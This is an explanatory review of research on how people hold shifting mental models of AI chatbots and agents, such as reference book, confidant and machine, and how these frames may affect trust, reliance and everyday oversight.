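# Inconsistent user mental models of AI and their effect on oversight

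## What is a mental model of AI, and what makes it inconsistent?

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system is, how it works and what it will do next. People form mental models of artificial intelligence (AI), as they do of thermostats and calculators, usually without any training. They then act on these models. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as an encyclopedia will check its answers differently from someone who thinks of it as a friend, and many people switch between these views depending on what they want that day. The two views can lead to conflicting expectations about where the system is likely to go wrong. It is unclear whether this inconsistency makes people worse at catching and stopping the system's mistakes, because few studies have measured both shifting views and the quality of checking in the same people.

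One person can hold several such views in a single evening. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can deduct the cost of a home office from her taxes. An hour later she tells it that she and her husband have stopped talking to each other, and asks what she should do. Before bed she connects the same chatbot to her email account and lets it answer the day's messages. Tax calculations, relationship advice and email drafting all appear among the everyday uses in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed about 138,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by 300 people.

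### Norman's account

Researchers who study computer use borrowed the term "mental model" from cognitive psychology. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguished four things. The target system, *t*, is the device itself. The conceptual model, *C(t)*, is an accurate, consistent and complete description of the device, such as an engineer or teacher might devise. The mental model, *M(t)*, is the user's own understanding of the device. *C(M(t))* is a scientist's description of that mental model. The difference between the last two limits the evidence about AI users, because an interview, questionnaire or chat log gives a researcher only *C(M(t))*, and two methods can produce different descriptions of the same person's beliefs.

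For Norman the purpose of a mental model is prediction: its owner should be able to "run" it in her head and see what the device will do. It need not be technically accurate, and usually isn't, so long as it works. From watching people use calculators, text editors, cameras and other devices he drew six observations:

- Mental models are incomplete.
- People have only a limited ability to run them.
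- They are unstable, because people forget the details of a system, especially one they have not used for a while.
- They lack firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices.
- They are "unscientific": people keep up superstitious habits that they know to be needless, because the habits cost little effort.
- They are parsimonious: people will do extra physical work to spare themselves mental work.

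Norman asked people to think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems on three types of calculator. They pressed the CLEAR button several times before each problem, even on the types that did not need clearing. On one type they also pressed ENTER more than they had to, and one person explained the habit as "just a superstition, but it makes me feel more comfortable." Using a single rule for every calculator meant they did not have to remember which ones needed clearing. Norman concluded that most people's understanding of their devices is "full of inconsistencies, gaps, and idiosyncratic quirks."

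Inconsistency was therefore part of the concept decades before people could confide in a device. But Norman attributes instability largely to forgetting and mixing things up, and the woman with the chatbot forgot nothing between the tax question and the marriage question. A 1987 report on software users, *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, fits her case better because it allows that several mental models may coexist in one person. For instance, someone who designed a program and later used it might have two partly separate understandings of it. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. In their account, many models can operate at once, from general ones such as "AI" to specific ones such as "ChatGPT" or "friendly", and cues in the situation can activate them. A person's frame is the mental model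 she is using at a given moment, and frame switching is the move from one frame to another for the same system.

Researchers do not all use these terms this way. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* complain that the field often uses "mental model" interchangeably with related terms such as "folk theory". They add that its methods, which include interviews, prediction tests and free drawing, rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is. Two studies may therefore not be measuring quite the same thing.

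### Three frames in one evening

People need at least a rough conceptual model of the system to see what a frame leaves out. A chatbot like ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from huge amounts of text and writes by producing a likely continuation of the text so far, piece by piece. Nobody gave it a list of true statements about tax. Many chatbots can now look things up as well, but the model still composes the answer. *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, explains that, as a result, such a system may sound reflective but does not automatically track where information came from, whether the question hides important alternatives, or whether a general pattern fits the case at hand.

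An AI agent can also act, because developers connect its language model to tools that let it open a file, fill in a web form or send a message on the user's behalf. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes current uses ranging from sorting email to cyber espionage. An agent's mistake, such as sending the wrong email, can take effect before anyone notices it, whereas a chatbot's false statement has no effect until somebody believes it.

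The tax question implies that the woman sees the system as a reference book. Reference books go out of date and lack entries, so she may well ask whether the rule holds for the current year. But that frame gives her no reason to expect a rule the system has put together from plausible parts, since printed handbooks have editors to prevent that. She also doesn't expect the answer to depend on how she asked. If the law treats employees and the self-employed differently and she hasn't said which she is, she may get a correct rule that doesn't apply to her.

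With the marriage question, she begins to treat the AI as a confidant. Confidants can gossip, take offence or get bored, and she may choose her words with those risks in mind. She is unlikely to look for too much agreement, because it feels like what a good friend provides. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use language models, contrasts the models' "seamless but ultimately unchanging acceptance" with the way human therapists break and mend alliances to encourage growth. Treating the AI as a confidant also makes the written record easy to overlook. A friend's memory of a conversation fades, but the chats that Karnam and colleagues collected went back as far as December 2022, and their owners could donate them only because the company still had them.

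When she hands over her inbox, she treats the system as a machine. Machines do what they are set to do or break down visibly, so the failure she expects is a message that doesn't send. She does not expect the system to send a message that turns down an invitation she wanted to accept. Worse, if the system carries text over from one task to the next, it can draw on her account of the marriage when it explains to a colleague why she has been slow to reply. Sanchez and colleagues describe a real-world counterpart from programming. Programmers use a list called .gitignore to tell their version-control software which files to ignore. A user who believes that a coding agent cannot read those files may send sensitive data to an outside company. The user has applied a reasonable belief about the older tool to the agent, where it is wrong. This illustrates Norman's point about missing boundaries,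 with more at stake than with a calculator.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

Mental models of AI can be inconsistent between people even when each person's own model is consistent. The woman's husband might hand over the same inbox while thinking of the system as a secretary, and so expect it to ask before sending anything delicate. Surveys find plenty of disagreement of this sort, including over whether AI systems can feel. But if half the respondents call a chatbot a tool and half call it a companion, that does not show that any one of them holds both views.

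One person's mental model can also change over time. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university about their use of language models. One student had justified handing all coding tasks to the chatbot. After it supplied a function that did not exist, the student stopped doing this and set a new boundary for using it. Such a change may be learning, and the later mental model may be better.

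The evening example mainly shows inconsistency across tasks. Viana and colleagues found that their interviewees moved between several framings of the system within a single conversation as the subject changed. One student could defend using the chatbot in a research methodology by treating it as a calculator, whereas treating it as an independent collaborator would have broken academic norms. *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* (2025) cites evidence that users of voice assistants also alternate between seeing a person, a tool and a relational partner, depending on the task. In the donated ChatGPT histories, people most often used the system as an advisor on health and finance, as a companion for roleplay and mental health, and as an assistant for drafting emails. However, a language model assigned these labels, with 72% accuracy on a sample that humans had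 also labelled, and they describe how people behaved, which is only indirect evidence of what they believed.

Finally, what a person says can differ from what she does. One of Viana's interviewees called the system an untrustworthy "mathematical framework" but still felt obliged to thank it, because "I feel like I'm talking to that person." If asked, the woman with the tax question would probably say that the chatbot is just software, yet she apologized to it for rambling. Similarly, Norman's calculator users pressed a button they knew was unnecessary. Whether thanking a chatbot reveals a belief or only a habit is disputed.

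Only change over time, variation across tasks, and gaps between what someone says and does are inconsistencies within a person. The student interviews are direct evidence of these, but they come from a small group describing their own habits, and they did not measure whether students who switched frames caught fewer errors. Viana and colleagues suggest that switching frames lets people keep using a tool that repeatedly disappoints them. This is plausible, but interviews cannot establish it.

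Switching between frames is inconsistent only when the frames lead the user to incompatible predictions about the same property of the system. Seeing a phone as a camera and later as a map involves no such conflict. But if the woman treats the service as a reference book when she types her income into the tax question, and as a confidant when she describes her marriage, she expects it to retain nothing in the first case and to remember what she says in the second. Unless the service's settings changed in between, at least one of these expectations is wrong.

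### Oversight, trust and reliance

Oversight means checking, correcting, limiting or stopping an AI system. The European Union's AI Act has a formal version of it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk systems must enable the people assigned to oversee them to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
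- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button

The rules apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The first item on the list in effect requires a good mental model.

The legal duty applies to designated overseers of high-risk systems, but most oversight of AI falls outside it. A caseworker who reviews an AI system's recommendation on a benefits claim is overseeing the system, and so is a person who clicks "approve" before an agent deletes a folder. The woman at home is also overseeing AI when she looks up the tax rule, discounts the marital advice or reads an email before it goes out. She has no training or job description for this, and may not think of it as oversight.

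How closely she checks depends partly on trust. In *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal in an uncertain situation where they could lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of depending on the system. People often rely on systems they trust, but an operator may trust an automated system and lack the time to switch it on, and several of Viana's students kept depending on a tool they distrusted. There is also more than one kind of trust. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of people who use ChatGPT or the companion app Replika, measured willingness to take the chatbot's advice about school and work separately from willingness to admit one's worst mistakes to it. The tax question involves trusting the chatbot's advice, and the marriage question also involves trusting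 it with personal admissions.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can actually do. Lee and See illustrate too much trust and too little with cases from before chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions. A user who accepts a chatbot's spelling corrections but doubts its answers about tax law may be very well calibrated. Her trust becomes miscalibrated when it depends on how the conversation feels and that feeling doesn't track the system's reliability.

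In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) points out that users may overestimate how well they understand a system and can be wrong about whether their trust in it is well calibrated. Measuring calibration directly requires independent evidence of how the system performs. Heavy reliance on a system doesn't show that trust is well calibrated, because badly calibrated trust can also produce it.

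Automation bias and complacency are two lapses in oversight. Automation bias is giving an automated suggestion too much weight against other evidence or one's own judgement, as the woman would if she believed the chatbot over a letter from the tax office. Complacency is monitoring a system too little because one expects it to work, as she would if she stopped reading the outgoing emails after the first ten were fine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research on both, found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

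A parasocial relationship is a felt personal bond with a figure who does not return it in the usual way. Chatbots are a slightly odd case because they do reply, and at length. One participant in *A Conditional Companion* said, "I've told him many times I consider it a friend," switching from "him" to "it" within the sentence.

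## What do people think AI systems are, and do they change their minds?

Most Americans know what a chatbot does, but few know how it works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research put multiple-choice questions about AI to 2,301 US adults, and later released the full dataset. Punya Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, used it to see how well people understand the technology. Some 86% of respondents knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. On what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt, they divided like this:

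- 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database
- 28% thought it guesses which words should come next, from patterns it has learned (the correct answer)
- 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses
- 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer

Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% giving the correct answer and 44% choosing the database. The database answer is understandable, since many chatbots now search the web before answering, and respondents had no option for a system that searches first and then composes a reply. Still, the belief that a chatbot retrieves an exact answer that already exists is the clearest form of the reference-book frame.

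People knew a little more about how AI learns to write. About this, 39% of respondents correctly said that it read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules for writing and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Because only 28% were right about how a chatbot responds, at least 11% must have understood how it learns but not how it responds. These people may have a coherent mental model in which the chatbot has read many texts and now retrieves passages from them. Under that model, it could give an outdated answer but not one that nobody had written.

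The same data hint at inconsistency within individuals. About half the respondents (51%) knew that a "hallucination" is a case of AI making something up, while 21% thought the term meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Yet 66% believed that chatbots look up answers or follow a script. The 51% and the 66% must overlap by at least 17% of the sample, so some respondents knew that chatbots make things up but also believed they work in a way that gives them no obvious way to do so. People can evidently learn the term without changing their view of how chatbots work. Mishra was surprised that non-users were slightly more likely than users to understand hallucination (52% against 49%), but the survey's margin of error was 3.2 percentage points even for the whole sample, so this gap may be chance.

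Researchers call lay explanations like these folk theories. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analyzed focus groups in which ordinary people explained chatbots to one another. They found that people build their theories by interpreting technical terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own exchanges with a chatbot, and comparing it with familiar objects. These methods can lead the same person to different conclusions. She might infer from the term "machine learning" that the chatbot learns from her, from a comparison with Google that it looks things up, and from a long conversation that it understands her.

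Interviews show how such a theory affects what people check. For *Where Information Comes From*, researchers at the Center for News, Technology & Innovation watched weekly chatbot users in the United States and India share their screens and think aloud. Many spoke of chatbots "thinking" or "reading". Some used these words as shorthand, but for others the words added to a misunderstanding. They believed the chatbot had read the pages it linked to, so its summary must match them and there was no need to click. One Indian interviewee instead described a chatbot as "nothing but a library" of information that humans had stored, a belief that also gives users a reason not to open the sources.

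### From search engine to friend

Multiple-choice questions reveal only the beliefs that the survey's designers thought of. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) let people use their own words. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through the online platform Prolific and asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___." The researchers told them accuracy didn't matter. They chose metaphors because people often treat computers socially without realizing it, so they can't report it when asked directly.

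The team discarded invalid answers, including 276 that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, and kept 11,790. Software converted each metaphor into numbers representing its meaning and grouped similar ones. The researchers then merged the resulting 50 or so groups by hand into 20. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Teachers made up 3%, friends 2%, gods 1% and thieves 0.5%.

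To score how human-like each metaphor was, Cheng and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model that estimates which word best fills a blank. They replaced "AI" in the sentence with a blank and compared the probabilities of human and non-human pronouns:

*A* = log [ (*P*(he) + *P*(she)) / *P*(it) ]

For "AI is a teacher", the model assigns a much higher probability to "He is a teacher" than to "It is a teacher", so *A* is above zero and the metaphor counts as human-like. "AI is a library" would score below zero. The method is quick and applies the same test to every answer, but it measures how a sentence reads, which may differ from what its writer believes. Someone who calls AI a thief because companies trained it on artists' work is probably complaining about the companies, but the metaphor still gets a human-like score. A single score also can't fully capture a mixed metaphor, such as the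 participant's remark that "It's like if google pretended to be a human".

Over the whole period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% in relative terms. Americans compared AI to teachers, friends and assistants more often, and to computers and search engines less often. Their metaphors also became 41% warmer, measured by how closely the wording resembled words like "friendly". Companies were releasing much stronger models during these months, but the metaphors portrayed AI as 8% less competent.

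Cheng and colleagues recruited new participants each month and never asked anyone twice, so their data can't show whether individuals changed their minds. Suppose that 24 people in a hundred gave a human-like metaphor at the start and 32 did at the end. Eight people might have changed their view for good, or 20 might have moved towards a human-like view while 12 moved away from it. Nobody's beliefs might have changed, if most people hold both views and had used a chatbot for conversation more recently when asked at the end. All three would produce the same graph. The researchers describe their data as cross-sectional and recommend following the same individuals over time. They also lost the data for May to July 2024 because of technical problems, which leaves a gap before the final month.

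The monthly samples are better evidence of differences between people. Participants over 38 were more likely than younger ones to call AI a friend, while younger participants were more likely to call it a search engine, a genie or a child. Women, older people and people of colour gave more human-like metaphors on average. People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warm and competent also reported more trust in it, and this link was about as strong as the one between trust and frequent use. That is only a correlation, and because everyone gave a metaphor before answering the trust questions, thinking of a friendly one may have raised the trust some of them reported.

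*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a more recent British survey of 2,002 adults, conducted in December 2025. Respondents who used chatbots at least weekly rated how human-like their interactions typically felt. Most chose "slightly" (45%) or "moderately" (36%), while 12% said "not at all" and 5% said "completely". About four in ten thought the chatbots they used seemed either more male or more female.

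Because the question includes the word "typically", people have to average over everything they do with a chatbot. Someone who finds it mechanical when it fixes a spreadsheet but very human when she is upset might reasonably answer "moderately", and so might someone who always finds it moderately human-like. 81% of weekly users gave one of the two middle answers, and the survey cannot show whether they hold a steady middling view or switch between two extremes.

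The ways people use chatbots suggest that many have occasion to switch between mental models of them. Among weekly users, 91% used chatbots as practical tools at least occasionally, and 31% used them for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems, so at least 22% did both. A quarter had what the survey called deep and meaningful conversations, and 14% engaged in role-play. These figures measure use, though, and a person can ask a chatbot for marriage advice while still seeing it as a tool, much like a self-help book.

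Respondents' trust in chatbots also varied by subject. About 71% trusted them at least somewhat on public services, but only 38% did on personal relationships. Each respondent rated only two of the six subjects, so this mostly compares different people, but Enock and Margetts assigned the subjects at random, which makes the groups comparable. The sample came from Prolific and probably over-represents people who are comfortable online. About 93% of respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC.

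### Two views in one interview

To find out whether a person changes frames, researchers need to hear from them about more than one occasion. Between May and September 2025, Viana and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students for an hour each, all but one of them current users of language models. The students described using the models for programming, summaries, emails and, in half the cases, personal advice. The prepared questions covered failures, trust, growing reliance and what friends did with AI, but none asked what the students thought the system was. Their views came out in passing, which is a strength of the study because nobody had to choose between "tool" and "person" on a form.

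The researchers looked for two views in the transcripts. They recorded an instrumental view when a student described the system by its function, as a calculator or a service, and an anthropomorphic view when a student gave it human qualities, called it "he" or "she", or chatted with it about things unrelated to a task. Twenty-eight students voiced the instrumental view and 25 the anthropomorphic one. Twenty voiced both, which the researchers call "perception switching".

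The student who called the system a "mathematical framework" and thanked it anyway (P20 in the paper) gives the fullest example. P20 listed the food in the kitchen and asked for a recipe that used nothing else, but three times in a row the chatbot suggested something P20 would have had to buy. P20 learned to write stricter prompts, was sometimes rude in them, and then felt bad about the rudeness. P20 knew the chatbot was a robot, but said, "I still feel like I have to respect it." Viana and colleagues interpret the instrumental view as keeping P20's expectations realistic, and the anthropomorphic view as making the repeated corrections easier to tolerate.

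P20 clearly moves between frames, but this may not make P20's mental model inconsistent, in the sense of leading to incompatible predictions. P20 said they didn't expect politeness to improve the answers. If thanking the chatbot doesn't change what P20 expects from it or how closely P20 checks it, the habit doesn't harm oversight, however odd it looks next to the remark about probabilities. It could harm oversight if, for example, gratitude made P20 reluctant to reject a recipe.

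Another student, P11, got angry at a chatbot after repeated errors in some code and recalled pleading with it, "Please stop doing, you know. Stop doing this." P11 then told the interviewer, "I know that it's not human, and it doesn't have consciousness". Viana and colleagues treat this as a rapid shift between framings, and it may be one, but P11 addressed the first remark to the chatbot and the second to a researcher, some time later. People say things to machines that they would be embarrassed to defend in an interview. P11 may have had a single frame throughout the coding session and a different one when explaining the episode to a stranger. "Stop doing this" is also a reasonable instruction to give a language model, whether or not one thinks of it as human.

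P22, the student who defended using the chatbot by comparing it to a calculator, is a native Burmese speaker who used ChatGPT to put academic writing into English. P22 disclosed this in a qualifying paper, with screenshots. Some professors objected, and one who would not accept any use of AI lost a place on the examining board. The episode is weak evidence of switching, because P22 appears to have kept to the calculator comparison throughout, and a comparison made to persuade examiners may not reflect how P22 thinks of ChatGPT while using it.

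Some interviewees also clearly changed their minds over time. P33, the student who stopped handing over all coding tasks, worked in the statistical language R and had already noticed forgetting how to set up a data frame, the basic table in R. P33 thought the chatbot's code worked until a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. The invented function had "generated the output data that I wanted to see." P33 now goes first to the programmers' forum Stack Overflow or to Google Scholar, and asks the chatbot only when those fail, for ideas to look up there.

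Many students reacted like P33. Twenty-five of the 36 described losing trust after failures, and 22 stopped using the system for some tasks but kept it for others. P27 stopped asking it to find research papers because it made up "fake responses", but still used it for writing. The researchers applied the label "contradictory trust allocation" to students who trusted a chatbot with code or personal advice but not with summaries or citations, which may seem simpler. Some of these students may not have been contradicting themselves. If a system writes decent code but invents references, trusting only the code is what Lee and See call functional specificity.

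Viana and colleagues conclude that users do not gradually refine a single mental model as they gain experience, although P33's story looks more like gradual refinement. Both accounts can hold if experience mainly corrects the beliefs that failures test. For example, users can learn something about a chatbot's code when it invents a function, but they can't learn from an error message whether the chatbot deserves a thank-you.

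The figure of 20 students out of 36 counts everyone who voiced both views at any point in the hour, whether or not they remarked on a shift, so it doesn't show how common switching is. Viana and colleagues had a separate code for students who described their own switching, but their tables give only the broader count. That count is also close to what we would expect from how common each view was. With 28 students in one group and 25 in the other, at least 17 had to be in both, and about 19 would be if the two views were unrelated. We can conclude at most that holding one view did not seem to stop a student from holding the other.

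Some of the evidence for the anthropomorphic view may also reflect the grammar of students' first languages. Twelve of the 15 students who spoke English as a foreign language expressed this view, compared with 13 of the 21 native speakers. Many languages use "he" or "she" for ordinary objects, so a speaker of one of them may call a chatbot "he" without thinking of it as a person. With groups this small, the difference could equally be due to chance.

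The paper's boldest claim is that switching is deliberate and that users "actively manipulate" their own perceptions. P20 describes something like a chosen stance, but P11 describes getting carried away. Interviews are poorly suited to settling whether switching is deliberate because, as Viana and colleagues acknowledge, they capture only what people can consciously put into words. People asked to explain a habit also often supply a reason for it.

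This evidence is direct, but it comes from volunteers at one American university, in a profession where written work serves as proof of ability and admitting to AI use can be damaging. One researcher conducted all the interviews, and the team did not check its interpretations with the students. Other people, such as a retired man who uses a chatbot mainly for company, might switch less or not at all.

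### How researchers measure mental models

Much of the uncertainty comes from how researchers find out what people think. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez et al., 2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that they had two different aims. Some test whether people understand one particular system, such as a driver-assistance feature. Others look for people's general theories about a whole class of systems, as Searchlight's survey did. The studies also disagree about what a mental model contains. It may be an understanding of how the system behaves or how it works inside, an analogy, or a human-like image. Researchers tended to choose methods based on the type of system or the custom in their field more than on a theory of mental models.

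Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods into four groups. Each would give a different impression of a person who switches frames:

| Type of method | What the participant does | How a person who switches might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Talk led by the researcher | Answers interview or open-ended questions | As holding two views, if the talk covers several uses |
| Talk led by the participant | Thinks aloud while using the system, or explains it to someone else | As changing views between tasks, if the session includes several |
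| Structured judgements | Rates statements, or predicts what the system will do | As holding one view, possibly an average of two |
| Drawing and sorting | Draws the system, or sorts cards about it | As holding whichever view came to mind first |

The woman who asked a chatbot about her taxes, her marriage and her email in one evening could answer the questions in all three studies honestly without revealing that she switches between ways of thinking about it. Searchlight's survey would have made her pick one of four mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues would have collected a single metaphor from her, perhaps a search engine if she had just asked about her taxes, or a friend if she had just asked about her marriage. Enock and Margetts would have recorded how human-like the chatbot typically felt to her.

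Asking her twice would be an improvement, but a changed answer could mean that she switched frames, learned something in between, or never had a firm opinion and guessed both times. Guessing is a serious possibility, since 6% of a national sample believe that a human is typing the replies. To distinguish switching from guessing, a researcher would need to show that her answers follow the task over a period of weeks, so that she gives one answer whenever she asks the AI about money and another whenever she asks about her marriage.

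The researcher would also have to ask for predictions. Questions such as "Will it remember this next week?" and "Could it have made this up?" have right and wrong answers for a given system and its settings, so two conflicting replies would be a real inconsistency, and the researcher could tell which one was mistaken. Conflicting replies to "Is it more like a tool or a friend?" might only be different figures of speech. The researcher could also plant errors in the chatbot's answers to test whether the user misses more of them in one frame than in the other.

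Sanchez and colleagues list open questions for a research workshop planned for 2027, including how to capture mental models that keep changing as people use a system. One difficulty is that frequent questions may change the mental models they are meant to measure. For example, asking someone mid-conversation whether the chatbot could have made something up also reminds her that it could.

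## Why would one person hold conflicting views of the same system?

Psychologists and philosophers have at least five explanations for why the woman with the tax question apologized to a chatbot she would call just software. They disagree about whether she holds two conflicting beliefs or only one. The answer affects what could improve her oversight, because reminding her that the chatbot is a machine may do little if she never doubted it.

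### Social habits and quick judgements

The oldest explanation comes from experiments with desktop computers. Reeves and Nass wrote in *The Media Equation* (1996) that "all people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media," a term that included computers as well as television. In one experiment, a computer taught facts to two groups of people, using a male voice for one group and a female voice for the other. Those who heard the male voice later said that the computer knew more about technology than about romance, and those who heard the female voice said the reverse. People also rated a computer more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did.

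*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) argues that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly. They are so practised at politeness that they don't stop to ask whether it makes sense with a machine. Participants in the studies said they did not think of computers as human, and Nass and Moon concluded that anthropomorphism could not explain the results. If they are right, the woman has only one belief about the chatbot, that it is software, and she apologizes to it out of habit.

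But people may deny humanizing a computer because they are embarrassed to admit it or haven't noticed themselves doing it. Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, in *Model of dual anthropomorphism*, raise both possibilities and propose a dual-process account, in which a fast, automatic process (Type 1) classifies something as human-like and a slower, deliberate process (Type 2) may then correct that impression. The woman's apology would come from the fast process and her answer to an interviewer from the slow one.

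To test this, they had 40 students in Japan host a game of Jeopardy! with a robot contestant that had a head and arms. For half the students, the robot reacted to its results with gestures and cries such as "Yippee". Afterwards the researchers told some students that they would have to explain their answers in a discussion, to encourage slower thinking, and told the others that their answers would be anonymous. They then compared three measures:

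- a questionnaire about the robot's human traits, such as being sociable
- a reaction-time task, in which a picture of a robot appeared for a tenth of a second and students then had half a second to classify a silhouette as a human or an object
- the score out of 100 that students gave the robot when it asked them to rate its performance, as a test of politeness

The students' politeness scores were related to the reaction-time measure but not to the questionnaire, so what they said about the robot was a poor guide to how politely they treated it. This is only a correlation in a small group, and unlike a chatbot, the robot could wave its arms at them. If the result also holds for chatbots, surveys about whether a chatbot seems human will miss some of what drives people's behaviour.

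*Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, a 2024 experiment with 76 people, reports a similar split. Giving a chatbot a persona significantly affected "mindless" anthropomorphism (p = .01 for the whole statistical model) but not the "mindful" kind (p = .09). With so few people, the difference between these two results could easily be chance.

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour*, measured how quickly people chose between a mechanical description of a pictured robot, such as that it "tracked the girl's hand movements", and a mental one, such as that it "understood that the girl wants the ball". In the first experiment, the 79 participants took about 0.37 seconds longer to switch from a mental description to a mechanical one than to switch the other way. In later experiments, participants also had to remember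 a grid of black and white squares. A harder grid made people choose mental descriptions faster if they had to remember it while taking in the scene, but made no difference if it came later, while they were choosing.

Spatola and colleagues conclude that the social interpretation comes first by default but people can set it aside. However, their results concern speed. In the first experiment, participants switched about equally often in both directions, so the quick start for the human-like description did not mean that participants chose it more often.

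### A character and the machine behind it

Clark and Fischer (2023) argue in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* that these views may not contradict each other, because people treat a robot as a depiction of somebody, as they do a statue or a puppet. A visitor looking at Michelangelo's *David* can see a block of marble, a statue of a man, and the biblical David. She can say both "that is marble" and "that is David" without contradicting herself. In a robot, people can likewise see the machinery, the parts of it that represent a character, and the character itself. They engage with the character while appreciating that a machine produces it, just as theatregoers are horrified when Hamlet kills Polonius but don't call an ambulance.

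This would explain how people change perspective so fast. When a robot waiter said "Cheers!" to three Danes, one of them raised her glass and said "Cheers" back. A moment later she was talking to her companions in Danish, a language the robot hadn't used. Doing so in front of a person would have been rude. Owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo wrote online that they cared about it as a pal or family member, yet 75% of their posts also contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer".

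A person who gives seemingly conflicting answers about a system may be using its name for two different things. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell Robovie, so at least 49% must have said both. Clark and Fischer point out that "Robovie" can refer to the character in the first question and the machine in the second. The same ambiguity affects questions about chatbots. Someone who says that ChatGPT is kind and also that it is a computer program may mean the character in the first statement and the software in the second.

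Clark and Fischer also object that social responses can't be fully automatic if some people don't give them. In the Robovie study, 97% of participants returned the robot's greeting, but only 78% of people in a concert hall greeted the robot waiter, and 40% of those in a laboratory study greeted a talking wheelchair. Only some people are willing to play along. This variation is a good argument against the word "all" in Reeves and Nass's claim, though a response can still be automatic in the people who give it.

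Several philosophers have applied the idea of make-believe to chatbots. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, describe conversations with AI as an elaborate pretence in which users imagine that the system has a life of its own. Roberts develops this idea in *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026). The paper is a philosophical argument rather than an experiment, though Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* reported it as a study explaining why people love chatbots. Roberts argues that people can confide in a chatbot and then wipe its memory without guilt because they know that little is morally at stake. But some people do feel guilty, like P20, the student who felt bad about being rude to a chatbot.

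Roberts also warns that chatbots, unlike most fiction, mix the imaginary with the real, so a likeable character can discuss today's news and persuade people of things that are false. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, emphasizes the benefit of this mixture, arguing that people can learn about the world from a chatbot's output through make-believe, somewhat as they do from a scientific instrument. Both points apply to the woman with the chatbot, who may only pretend that it is a friend but will put its answer on a real tax return. Her pretence is harmful only if the character's friendliness stops her from checking the answer as she would check software. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that viewing chatbots as fiction gives some insight but does not resolve worries about dependency and delusion.

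### Loneliness and the need to predict

These accounts explain little about why the same person would humanize a chatbot at one time and not at another. One possible reason comes from the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, who proposed in 2007 that people anthropomorphize more when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind, when they want to understand and predict something's behaviour, and when they want social contact. Several papers covered by *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) apply this idea to chatbots.

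The last two are needs, which change with the situation. The woman wants company when she asks about her marriage, but not when she asks about a tax deduction. When she hands over her inbox, she wants to know what the system will do next, and imagining it as a secretary with intentions is an easy way to guess. Viana and colleagues suggest that switching views helps people keep using a disappointing tool, which may be another motive.

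Experimental evidence supports a role for loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites work by Epley and colleagues in which people attributed more mind to AI agents after being told they were the type to end up alone. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of influences by having language models play the users. Nine of 13 personal characteristics increased mind attribution on average. Attachment anxiety, roughly a fear of losing people one is close to, increased it, as the theory predicts. The assistant's social style made almost no difference.

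But the results changed with the model used to simulate the user. They may reflect how language models have learned to write anxious characters, which may differ from how anxious people behave. Attachment anxiety is also fairly stable, so it could more easily explain why two people see a chatbot differently than why one person's view changes within an evening.

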